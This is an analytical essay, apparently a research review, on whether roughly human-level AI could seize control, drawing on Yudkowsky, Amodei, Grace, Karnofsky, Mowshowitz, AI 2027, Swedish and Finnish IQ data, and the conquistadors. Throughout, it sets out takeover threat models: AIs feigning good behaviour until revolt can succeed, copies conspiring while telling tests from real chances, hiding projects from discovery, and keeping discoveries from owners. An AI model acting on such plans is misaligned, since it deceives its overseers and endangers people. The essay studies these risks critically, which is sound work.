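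The story shows why a guard who needs a minute to react could not contain such prisoners, but speed isn't their only advantage. The average IQ in this world is 140, the aliens would be unintelligent even at normal speed, and the aliens' physics allows nanotechnology. Humanity also pursues one secret plan for half a billion years, and nobody gives it away. At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, three days would give an AI between one and ten months to think, which is useful but far less time than humanity has in the story.

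Yudkowsky's own moral is that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has done AI research at Amazon and Google Brain, objects to claims like this, in which a machine draws impossible conclusions from almost no data.

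The story suggests that a lack of new data limits even fast thinkers. The third picture forces people to revise their theory, but the fourth adds little and the next three look much as expected. Although people have ten years to study each picture, they learn little more until the aliens show them something new. Captors who control the supply of data therefore keep some power over faster minds. But an AI with internet access would start with far more to read than the people in the story had.

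Yudkowsky gave a less fanciful example in his 2021 exchange with Tallinn. He imagined John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers, with the ability to run some trains of thought very fast, read his own source code and test altered versions of himself. Yudkowsky thought this von Neumann could very likely improve himself into a superintelligence, unless he held back for fear of damaging his goals. He added that noticeably less brilliant people might do it too.

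This supports a different conclusion from Karnofsky's, because von Neumann wins by becoming smarter than humans. If Yudkowsky is right, the limits of human-level intelligence would matter only briefly. But access to one's own code is less helpful than it sounds, because a modern AI's program is fairly short and its abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that training produced and researchers understand poorly. AI researchers can already read those numbers, so a digital von Neumann would have to do research much as they do, running experiments on expensive computers, though he could think much faster between experiments.

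### A plan that anyone can follow

In 2023 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the reverse approach and imagined a superintelligence without surprising ideas. His AI is loose on the internet, thinks much faster than people and can copy itself, but it cannot improve its own intelligence, invent fundamentally new technology or control minds. It has to follow a plan that anyone can understand. It makes money, pays or persuades people to do things for it, stops rival superintelligences from appearing and gathers power until its own people are in charge. Then it automates the infrastructure and no longer needs humans.

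Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers whether each step of the AI's plan would work if the earlier ones had. Most accepted that the AI could make money and hire people. They were split over whether it could stop its rivals, with 48.6% saying no and 43.7% saying yes. On the plan as a whole, 34.1% favoured the AI and 49.1% did not. The poll is not evidence of whether the plan would work, but it helps to identify the steps people disagree about. Mowshowitz thought that the AI would win, and that stopping its rivals was the only step in serious doubt, since other AIs of equal ability could fight back.

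He also asked why people so rarely try the plan if it is so simple, which is an awkward question for his own side. Small groups have sometimes taken control of states, but modern societies have many weak points that nobody exploits. He answered that people have too little time and skill, cannot rely on their accomplices, fear retaliation and mostly don't want power that badly. An AI with many loyal copies would escape several of these limits. One reader was less satisfied, and thought that anyone who believes the world is so fragile should be wary of their conclusions until they can explain why it has held up.

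The restriction also limits only the AI's ideas. Mowshowitz's AI still negotiates, conceals and manages better than any human, and a simple plan can depend heavily on how well someone carries it out. His scenario is therefore better evidence about simple plans than about human-level minds.

Amodei's imagined minds are a little above human level too. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" has 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or engineer, who think ten times as fast as we do. He asks what a national security adviser should make of its sudden appearance. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world, through military force or influence, if it chose to. He does not think that AIs would inevitably choose to, or even that theory shows they probably would.

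Amodei compares this country with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which other states rightly feared. But both had territory, factories and armies, and neither conquered the world. A datacenter stands on someone else's land, and its owner controls the power supply. The comparison holds only if the geniuses can use their intelligence to gain similar assets before anyone stops them.

Other readers thought Amodei had underestimated what his nation of geniuses could do. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on his essay, objects that such a nation would obviously make rapid progress in AI and go on to improve itself. A reader of the commentary replied that the geniuses would see the danger of building minds much smarter than their own, and would wait until they could control the result. If so, AIs might stay near human level for longer than the objection supposes, because they would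 face the same control problem that people now face with them.

### Steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Even a very fast mind has to wait for deliveries and votes. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *f* of the time a project needs, and that an AI does this part *s* times as fast. The thinking shrinks from *f* to *f*/*s*, while the remaining 1 − *f* stays as it was. Therefore

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

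Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If half of the work is waiting, even instant thought only doubles the pace. If thinking makes up 90% of the work, the project can go at most ten times as fast. Software and finance are probably near the bottom of the table, and building factories is nearer the top. Persuasion depends on how quickly the other person reads and answers.

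Amodei develops the same idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would add, as economists ask how much an extra worker or machine would add to production. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He names five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the physical world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

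Amodei's main example is biology, where cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. He nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. In terms of the formula, a tenfold gain from very fast thinking means unavoidable waiting takes up about a tenth of the time. He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical that anyone could fit a hundred years into one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments a minimum number of times.

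Research can also be delayed because nobody has had the right idea. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but Amodei points out that it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. More experiments might not have led them to the idea sooner. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many bottlenecks over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

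On LessWrong, readers of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* wanted him to go further. One asked how he could be confident that a bottleneck would hold against many times more intellectual work than civilization has ever spent on any topic. Another suggested that human-like robots could speed up real experiments at least tenfold. If the physical steps go *p* times as fast, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*p* + *f*/*s*).

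With *f* at 0.9, *s* at 1,000 and *p* at 10, the project goes about 92 times as fast instead of 9.9 times. Speeding up physical work would help far more here than speeding up thought even further.

Some of Amodei's limits would constrain a lawbreaking AI less. He assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect laws and regulations, but one attempting a takeover could skip safety reviews and permits. It would then have to hide, though, and slow physical work would give people more time to notice it. As an invented example, suppose a project would take a human team ten years, and each month there is a 5% chance that someone discovers and stops it. If 90% of the project is thinking and the AI thinks a thousand times as fast, the work takes about a year and has a 54% chance of finishing. If only half is thinking, it takes about five years and has a 5% chance. A physical bottleneck can therefore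 protect people even when the project is feasible.

This protection disappears when an AI does not need to hide. People might watch every stage of the work and welcome it, because they profit from it or don't see where it leads.

### Getting things done in the physical world

Amodei calls the geniuses' lack of bodies the best counterargument to his view that they could take over. He answers that they could control existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and design better ones. He also doubts they would need bodies, since many people already act on behalf of someone they have never met.

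Money and network access suit an AI best, because it can use both from a computer. But both depend on other people's cooperation, and a bank can freeze an account. Hired workers can do physical work from the first day, but they work at human speed, ask questions and sometimes go to the police. Using robots would avoid the risk of being reported, but there are still too few general-purpose robots to do most of the work that people do.

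Grace stresses that anyone's power depends heavily on what society allows them to do. A person's influence varies enormously with whether they have a job, an income, citizenship or high office. AIs may have none of these, their earnings may go to their owners, and people can choose to keep it that way.

Karnofsky expects people to choose otherwise. He thinks AI labour would be so profitable that companies would use AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. In his scenario, hostile AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and revolt only when they have a real chance of winning. One reader replied that slave revolts have historically failed, and that owners who knew their AIs might rebel would take precautions. This reply is somewhat reassuring, but only if owners do know of the risk and can take precautions without losing too much business.

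In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described how AIs could turn a surplus of thinking into physical power. He argued that they could begin by using their expertise to direct human workers, who would do the physical work. Car factories could switch to making robots, much as American carmakers switched to military production in the Second World War. The robots could then help build more factories and more robots.

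He looks to the car industry because of its scale. It makes about 90 million vehicles a year. At roughly 1.5 tonnes each, the same weight of material would make more than a billion 100-kilogram robots. Weight is a crude guide, because a robot needs far more motors, gears and sensors per kilogram than a car does. How quickly robots can help to make more robots matters more in the long run. A million robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, or in two and a half years if it doubled every three months.

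*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a similar build-up. Hundreds of thousands of AI copies, thinking dozens of times as fast as people, do AI research and create superintelligent successors. The American government fears that China will overtake it, so it lets the successors run special economic zones full of robot factories. In one of the two endings, the AIs wipe out humanity once robots can keep the economy going without people.

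By then the AIs in *AI 2027* are far beyond human level, so the scenario does not show how far human-level AIs could get. But the AIs get their factories largely because governments want the output and fear their rivals, and those motives could help human-level AIs too. In both accounts, people spend a long time helping to build the machines that could overpower them, and could stop during that time if they recognised the danger and could agree to give up the profits.

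AIs will depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips until robots can do this work. A reader of Karnofsky's essay argued that an AI could not safely kill everyone without enough robots to run power stations, drive lorries and build more robots, and guessed that this would take at least many thousands of humanoid robots. Another reader replied that the AI could get by on existing chips and scrap for decades while it rebuilt. Neither had much evidence for their numbers, but today's robots are clearly not ready to run such an economy.

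However, an AI would not need to replace human workers to take over. A conqueror usually wants farms and power stations to keep working, and an AI that controlled governments could leave most people in their jobs. The workers would still have some power, since they could strike or sabotage the machines. AIs' dependence on human labour is therefore a better reason to doubt that they would quickly exterminate humanity than to doubt that they could take control.

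### How much of the thinking serves a takeover

Grace also uses von Neumann as an example, but reaches a much less alarming conclusion than Yudkowsky. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and von Neumann's arrival did not let them finish almost immediately. Grace thinks people often confuse what one person can do with what a whole society can do, and so imagine that something slightly smarter than a human would quickly produce better technology than humans have. For the Manhattan Project, that confusion would be an error by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

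Grace argues that people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate what they learn. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI that can read the internet already has much of this shared knowledge, and Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. But one more clever mind adds very little to the total. She concludes that the outcome probably depends on the AIs' total cognitive labour. They probably could take over the world if together they matched a million present-day civilizations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

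Karnofsky's argument, like Grace's, is about numbers, but they differ over how fast the numbers would grow and what the AIs would be working on. In one future that Grace describes, AI thinking starts as a tiny fraction of the world's total and takes several decades to become most of it. Meanwhile, most AIs do the jobs people give them, and people gain experience dealing with the ones that try to grab power.

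Suppose that 1% of an AI's copies secretly work towards a takeover. With 30,000 copies, that makes 300 conspirators, about as many as a modest criminal organisation. If there were 300 million copies, each just as clever and dishonest as before, there would be three million conspirators, more than the active armed forces of any country.

The share of copies that would join a conspiracy need not be small, though. Copies of the same model, given similar instructions, tend to behave alike, so either almost all or almost none of them might join. If almost all would, developers could find out by testing a few, unless the copies can tell a test from a real opportunity.

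## Evidence from human differences: do more intelligent people gain more power?

If intelligence reliably brought power, the most powerful people would tend to be the most intelligent. Sweden is the best place to check, because for decades its army gave almost every man an intelligence test at about 18, and researchers can link the scores to the men's later jobs and incomes. They took the test before they had careers, so success in life cannot have raised their scores. But the army tested only men, and researchers have to judge power by office and pay.

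The studies report their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On the usual IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points, and a person one standard deviation above average outscores about 84% of people.

### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared the intelligence test scores of Swedish politicians born between 1951 and 1980 with those of other men. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Family background accounts for only a small part of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

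So ability helps, but many people who score higher than politicians have much less power. The table gives averages for 2011 on the army's scale from 1 to 9, where the average man scores about 5 and one standard deviation is two points. A psychologist gives the leadership score after an interview, rating qualities such as maturity, initiative and emotional stability.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
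|---|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores and almost the same leadership score as members of parliament, which suggests that very intelligent people don't make poor leaders, although the economists' scores might suggest that they do. Among all the men with both scores, the correlation was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before the interview, which may have influenced their ratings, and they interviewed only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test. They also rated teenagers who did not yet lead anyone, so the ratings can't show how followers respond to a leader far cleverer than themselves.

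The pattern is much the same in business. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets of more than about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% on the psychologist's rating, was taller than 74%, and was paid more than 99.9%.

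Adams and her co-authors then combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicts who becomes a chief executive. The psychologist's rating got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height the rest, so a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. On this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive scored higher than 95% of men, but more than 60,000 men scored higher than he did. Many of them had gone into medicine or research, but about 18,000 were managers, more than a hundred for every man who ran a large company. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

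The army tested each man only once, on a fairly coarse scale, and the resulting measurement error makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Even so, luck, contacts, experience and skills that the army didn't test could explain much of the difference between being in the top 5% in ability and the top 0.1% in pay. Founders may be a closer comparison for takeover than hired executives, because nobody appoints them. In this study, founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the heads of companies that no family controlled.

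### Wanting power

If an intelligent person never runs for office, we learn little from their lack of political power about whether intelligence helps people gain it. Finland's army tested conscripts' cognitive ability and also measured their "leadership motivation", meaning how much they liked taking charge and influencing other people. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues found that men who later won seats on local councils had scored between 0.12 and 0.35 standard deviations above the population average on three cognitive tests, and 0.44 above it on leadership motivation.

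Members of the Finnish parliament stood out more, averaging 23.5 on the 30-question motivation scale, compared with 14.7 for the population and 19.2 for men with a graduate degree. But they scored slightly lower than those graduates on the verbal and arithmetic tests. The parliamentary sample is small, with fewer than a thousand candidates including those who lost, but the difference in motivation is large.

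So the cleverest people don't hold the most power partly because they don't want it as much. We can set this aside by comparing only people who sought office. In Sweden in 2011, unsuccessful council candidates averaged 5.5 on the cognitive scale, councillors 5.9, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4. Average ability still rises with office, but the gap between failed candidates and members of parliament is less than half a standard deviation. An AI that was determined to gain power would have the motivation that many clever people lack. The Swedish figures suggest that adding this motivation to high intelligence improves a person's chances but comes nowhere near guaranteeing success.

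### Whether intelligence stops mattering at the top

When extrapolating from people to machines, it matters whether extra intelligence still helps those who already have a lot of it. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seemed to show that it does not. Among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

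Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, a blog post, connects it with a mathematical model by Denrell and Liu. In the model, simulated agents of varying skill go through many trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled agents do well, but moderately skilled agents are much more common, and enough of them get lucky early to fill most of the top places. Average skill at the top can therefore fall even though more skill always improves an agent's chances, so a plateau among top earners doesn't prove that extra intelligence has stopped helping.

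The plateau does not appear in every study, either. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. In both countries, ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. Hardly any men in the top 1% had very low scores, and as a group they scored a standard deviation above men with median earnings.

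In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an early draft of the Finnish work, Terviö (2023) called the difference from Sweden a mystery. The Finnish statistics office had also replaced the highest wages with a single lower figure, which if anything should have hidden a steep rise at the top. Even in Finland, the average cognitive score of the top 1% of earners was only at the 80th percentile. The countries differ on whether the curve bends up or down at the top, but in both, many of the best-paid men are clever without being exceptional.

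The sums are also modest. Grace cites estimates that a person with an IQ of 130 earns between about $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than a person of average IQ, which is not enough to gain control of a government. Pay also depends on where someone works. Böhm, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, found no evidence that talent in Swedish finance had improved while wages there soared.

### Authority that other people grant

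In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals. Someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

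Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. He grants that an AI could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But companies train AIs mainly on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at those tasks brings much power.

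He also distinguishes individuals from societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ predicts a nation's success much better than an individual's, because clever people benefit those around them. The comparison between nations is hard to interpret, since wealth also pays for the schools and health care that raise test scores. Trevithick's case is clearer, because he made other people more powerful without gaining much himself. An AI whose owners keep what it earns might do the same.

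Patel's readers replied that intelligence can still matter even if other things do too. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Nordic figures support this point, since men with very low scores almost never reach the top. Adams et al. describe the traits they studied as apparently necessary but not sufficient. Some minimum level of ability seems to be required, and above it other things determine most of the outcome.

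Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, which an IQ test barely measures. A machine that met it would outperform the best politicians at judging an audience's mood, as well as physicists at physics. Tests of abstract reasoning therefore understate how useful such a machine's abilities would be. The Swedish results give a rough idea of how much a broader measure helps. The median large-company chief executive is in the top 17% on cognitive ability alone, and in the top 5% when the measure also includes the psychologist's rating and height. That is a real improvement, but still far from the top 0.1%.

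### The real von Neumann

Jaan Tallinn, in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, pointed out that John von Neumann "did not take over the world". Von Neumann was among the cleverest people of his century, but he couldn't speed up or rewrite his own mind, as Yudkowsky's imagined version of him could. He had influence as an adviser to the American government on nuclear weapons and a member of its Atomic Energy Commission, but elected politicians made the decisions.

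Von Neumann's life is some evidence that exceptional intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. But he never tried to take over the world, so his life doesn't show what he would have achieved if he had. He also had only one body and died at 53, limits an AI might not share.

His career fits another reply, that powerful people hire intelligent ones. A minister who employs economists doesn't need to understand economics as well as they do. This helps explain why rulers need not be geniuses. Even if a ruler's own intelligence is only weakly linked to power, that power may still depend on the intelligence of advisers. However, advisers have mostly remained advisers, which counts against the idea that the cleverest party ends up in charge.

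That arrangement depends on conditions that might not hold for AI. A minister can ask another economist for a second opinion or dismiss one who gives bad advice, and the economists compete for the job. If the same AI advised every ministry, the second opinion could come from a copy of the first adviser. And a government that relied on that AI for most of its work might struggle to dismiss it. So the history of clever human advisers is most reassuring if people use several independent AIs and can do without any one of them.

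### What one mind adds to a society

Grace's argument about shared knowledge, illustrated by the Stone Age genius, would also explain why individual genius brings so little power. She writes that human-level intelligence alone gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". People today have access to much the same technology whatever their IQ, so geniuses live more or less like everyone else.

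Grace points out that someone twice as clever as any other person can't buy technology that is twice as good, because it doesn't exist. They can only earn a larger share of what everyone else can buy too. Inventing something better would take a society's worth of work. She thinks that if any individuals halved the work the Manhattan Project needed, they were probably the people running it, not the scientists.

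She allows for an exception. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, working together won't let them solve one either. The first AI that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it can solve problems that all of humanity can't. How much a single superior mind adds therefore depends on whether many people can share the work, as they did in building the atomic bomb, or whether the task requires an idea that nobody else can have. A takeover would probably involve both kinds of task. The Finnish records suggest that ability matters a lot for having new ideas. Terviö cites research in which about 7% of the men with the highest scores for spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

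Grace adds that reading the internet may not teach AIs everything a society knows. People pick up habits and customs by living among others, and a factory's owner benefits from its engineers' work without knowing how they did it. A greater obstacle is that most of the AIs' work would go to customers and owners. A household today sells its labour rather than trying to build a private civilization, and she sees no reason why a moderately superhuman AI would do otherwise. This seems right for an AI that depends on the economy and has ordinary aims. But an AI that secretly wanted control could keep some discoveries to itself and sell the rest, although its owners might notice.

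Many arguments about AI assume that greater intelligence eventually overcomes any disadvantage in resources, and Grace says she knows of no reason to believe it. Whether it does depends on how fast the cleverer side gains and how long it can continue. Take an invented case in which one side starts with 1% of the world's wealth and earns 10% a year, while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. The cleverer side's wealth relative to the rest grows by a factor of 1.10/1.03 each year, so it draws level after

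ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03) ≈ 70 years.

Few people could keep this up for 70 years, and their heirs might be less able. An AI would not age, and it might grow much faster than 10% a year. But everyone else would have a long time to see what was happening, and could tax it, break it up or copy its methods.

### Copies, self-improvement and the width of the human range

One of Patel's readers objected that even a single AI is a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it has learned. People can do none of this, and they can't do much to raise their own intelligence either. The objection is sound, and it limits what we can learn from the Nordic records, since every man in them had one body and one career. But if an AI's power comes from copying itself, then Patel and Grace are right that power comes from many minds working together, and the worry is that an AI could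 supply those minds by itself.

Human evidence gives almost no information about whether AI self-improvement would run quickly or stall, because nobody has seen a person improve themselves on the scale imagined for AI. Education and practice improve people's skills, but people can't use those skills to design better brains for themselves.

Another common reply is that people are too alike for comparisons among them to show much, since their brains are all roughly the same size and design. On a scale of intelligence that also included a mouse, a villager and von Neumann might be almost side by side, so it would be no surprise that they had similar amounts of power.

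Grace answers that the human range is often wide, using chess as her example. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many game points as the weaker player. She puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 Elo points. Her figure for the gap between amateur play and random moves is somewhere from 400 to 2,800, a rough guess from an online forum. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about four decades to cross the range of human skill.

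The wide range of human chess ability is good evidence against the view that all people are practically equal. But chess ratings reflect years of practice as well as talent, so general ability may not vary as widely. Grace also compares the human range with the space below human players, whereas extrapolating to superintelligence depends on the space above them, which could be large enough to make the human range narrow by comparison.

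### Humans and chimpanzees

Introductions to AI risk often rely on Bostrom's comparison between humans and other apes. Chimpanzees are much stronger than we are, but their survival depends on what we decide to do with their forests. A machine that surpassed us in intelligence by as much as we surpass chimpanzees might dominate us in the same way.

Grace thinks this gets the cause wrong, because "humans without their culture are much like other animals". History gives her some support. For most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours lived in small bands and had little control over their surroundings. Most of the growth in human power came in the last ten thousand years, much too quickly for biological evolution to be the main cause. Stored knowledge, larger populations and better cooperation explain it far better.

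However, culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes never learn to hold a conversation or read a book. Something about human brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, and Grace suggests that abilities useful for communication may be part of it. On that view, our ancestors crossed a threshold after which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. The comparison with chimpanzees then shows that one particular mental change had enormous consequences, but not that each further step in intelligence brings a similar increase in power.

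An AI might cross a comparable threshold by passing on everything it learns to its copies. This could improve on human culture about as much as speech improved on gestures, though nobody knows whether it would. An AI that only reasoned somewhat better than people and shared its results with them would not cross that threshold.

The two situations also differ in our favour. At least at the start, people can design AI, inspect it, switch it off and use its inventions, whereas chimpanzees could do none of this with humans. But the chimpanzees' case shows that when the difference in ability is large enough, the weaker side may be unable to understand what is happening to it, let alone prevent it.

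### Extrapolating beyond the human range

A rough calculation from the Swedish figures shows how little they can say about a mind far outside the human range. Suppose that cognitive scores follow a bell curve in the population, and another of the same width among members of parliament, whose average is 0.84 standard deviations higher. A man who is *z* standard deviations above average is then

e^(0.84*z*)

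times as likely to sit in parliament as a man of average ability. With an IQ of 130, *z* is 2 and he is about 5.4 times as likely. Sweden had 349 members of parliament and about seven million adults, so at any given time his chance of holding a seat is roughly one in 5,000, compared with one in 29,000 for the average man. High intelligence multiplies his chances, and he will still almost certainly never sit in parliament.

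If we extend the formula to an imaginary man ten standard deviations above average, his chance is about one in six. At 13 standard deviations, the formula gives a probability of almost 2, which is impossible. The relationship must change somewhere beyond the range of people the army tested, and we can't determine where or how from their scores. It might level off, because even a clever campaign can win only a limited number of votes. It might also jump, if a mind that intelligent found a way to gain power without elections.

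The same records are a much better guide to an AI that is only as clever as the cleverest people, runs as a single copy and has to rise through human institutions as people do. Its position would be like that of the 18,000 Swedish managers who had better traits than the typical head of a large company, very few of whom got to run one.

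## Evidence from history: how small groups have taken control

Some people have gained power much faster than they could have through an ordinary career. In the early 1500s a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas, and since 1950 small groups, mostly army officers, have seized governments more than two hundred times. None of these people was superhuman, so their successes are evidence of how much control human-level minds can take. But they had things an AI might lack, such as soldiers under their command, and it is often hard to tell how much their cleverness contributed.

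### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes three conquerors in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés got an audience with the emperor, took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. The expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The people of Tenochtitlán then rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.

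Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, captured him in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months before murdering him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. Spain did not control the whole region until 1572.

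Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize, for the king of Portugal, the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. He took Goa and Malacca, and Malacca alone had far more people and soldiers than he had. But his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed the plan by that year.

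Kokotajlo offers these cases against the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and knew little about the places they invaded. They also fought one another, and Pizarro's side had a civil war during its conquest. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not by much. He concludes that takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think.

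A conqueror also doesn't have to defeat everyone at once. In his later talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle. By the final assault on Tenochtitlán, only about one in a hundred of Cortés's soldiers was Spanish. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

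### Technology, experience and disease

Horses, steel and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but it is easy to overrate them. The guns, for example, took about two minutes to reload. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that steel armour was the most important technology in Cortés's conquest, ahead of horses, steel weapons and guns. After reading more, he said in a talk that many Spaniards had exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

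Kokotajlo also asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

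If this is right, the conquests show what experience and moderately better technology can achieve, but they are weak evidence about intelligence. Nobody has shown that the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that an advantage in intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for Cortés, but the conquests don't test this. An AI that has read every history of conquest would know far more about the subject than Cortés did, though its opponents could read the same books.

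Much of the evidence for the conquerors' cunning also comes from the conquerors themselves. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that they wrote extensive letters and memoirs that presented the invasion as a just war and the local people as childlike. They had good reason to exaggerate how easily they outwitted their opponents.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the AI Impacts post, argued that Kokotajlo had overlooked the main cause, which was disease. Europeans carried smallpox, measles and other diseases to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths started the civil war. Barnett noted that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. In his view, a lesson about AI would have to concern engineered pandemics, because a small advantage in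 strategy did not defeat these empires.

Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even after a 90% fall in population, Pizarro would still have beaten an empire 1,000 times the size of his force, which is nearly as surprising as beating one 10,000 times its size. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, the harvest fails, and many survivors are too ill to fight. He added that Afonso took ports rather than empires, and that successful campaigns of that kind are common.

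They also disagreed about the death toll. Kokotajlo thought that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests and that later epidemics killed many more. He compared this with the Black Death, which killed a similar share of Europeans, yet small bands of adventurers did not take over their governments. He briefly included a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

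The order of events in Mexico gives each of them some support. Cortés used diplomacy and trickery to win his most important allies and capture the emperor before smallpox reached the Aztecs. But he lost control of Tenochtitlán after a few months, and his lasting victory came after the epidemic. Without the disease, he might never have retaken the city.

### Whose conquest was it?

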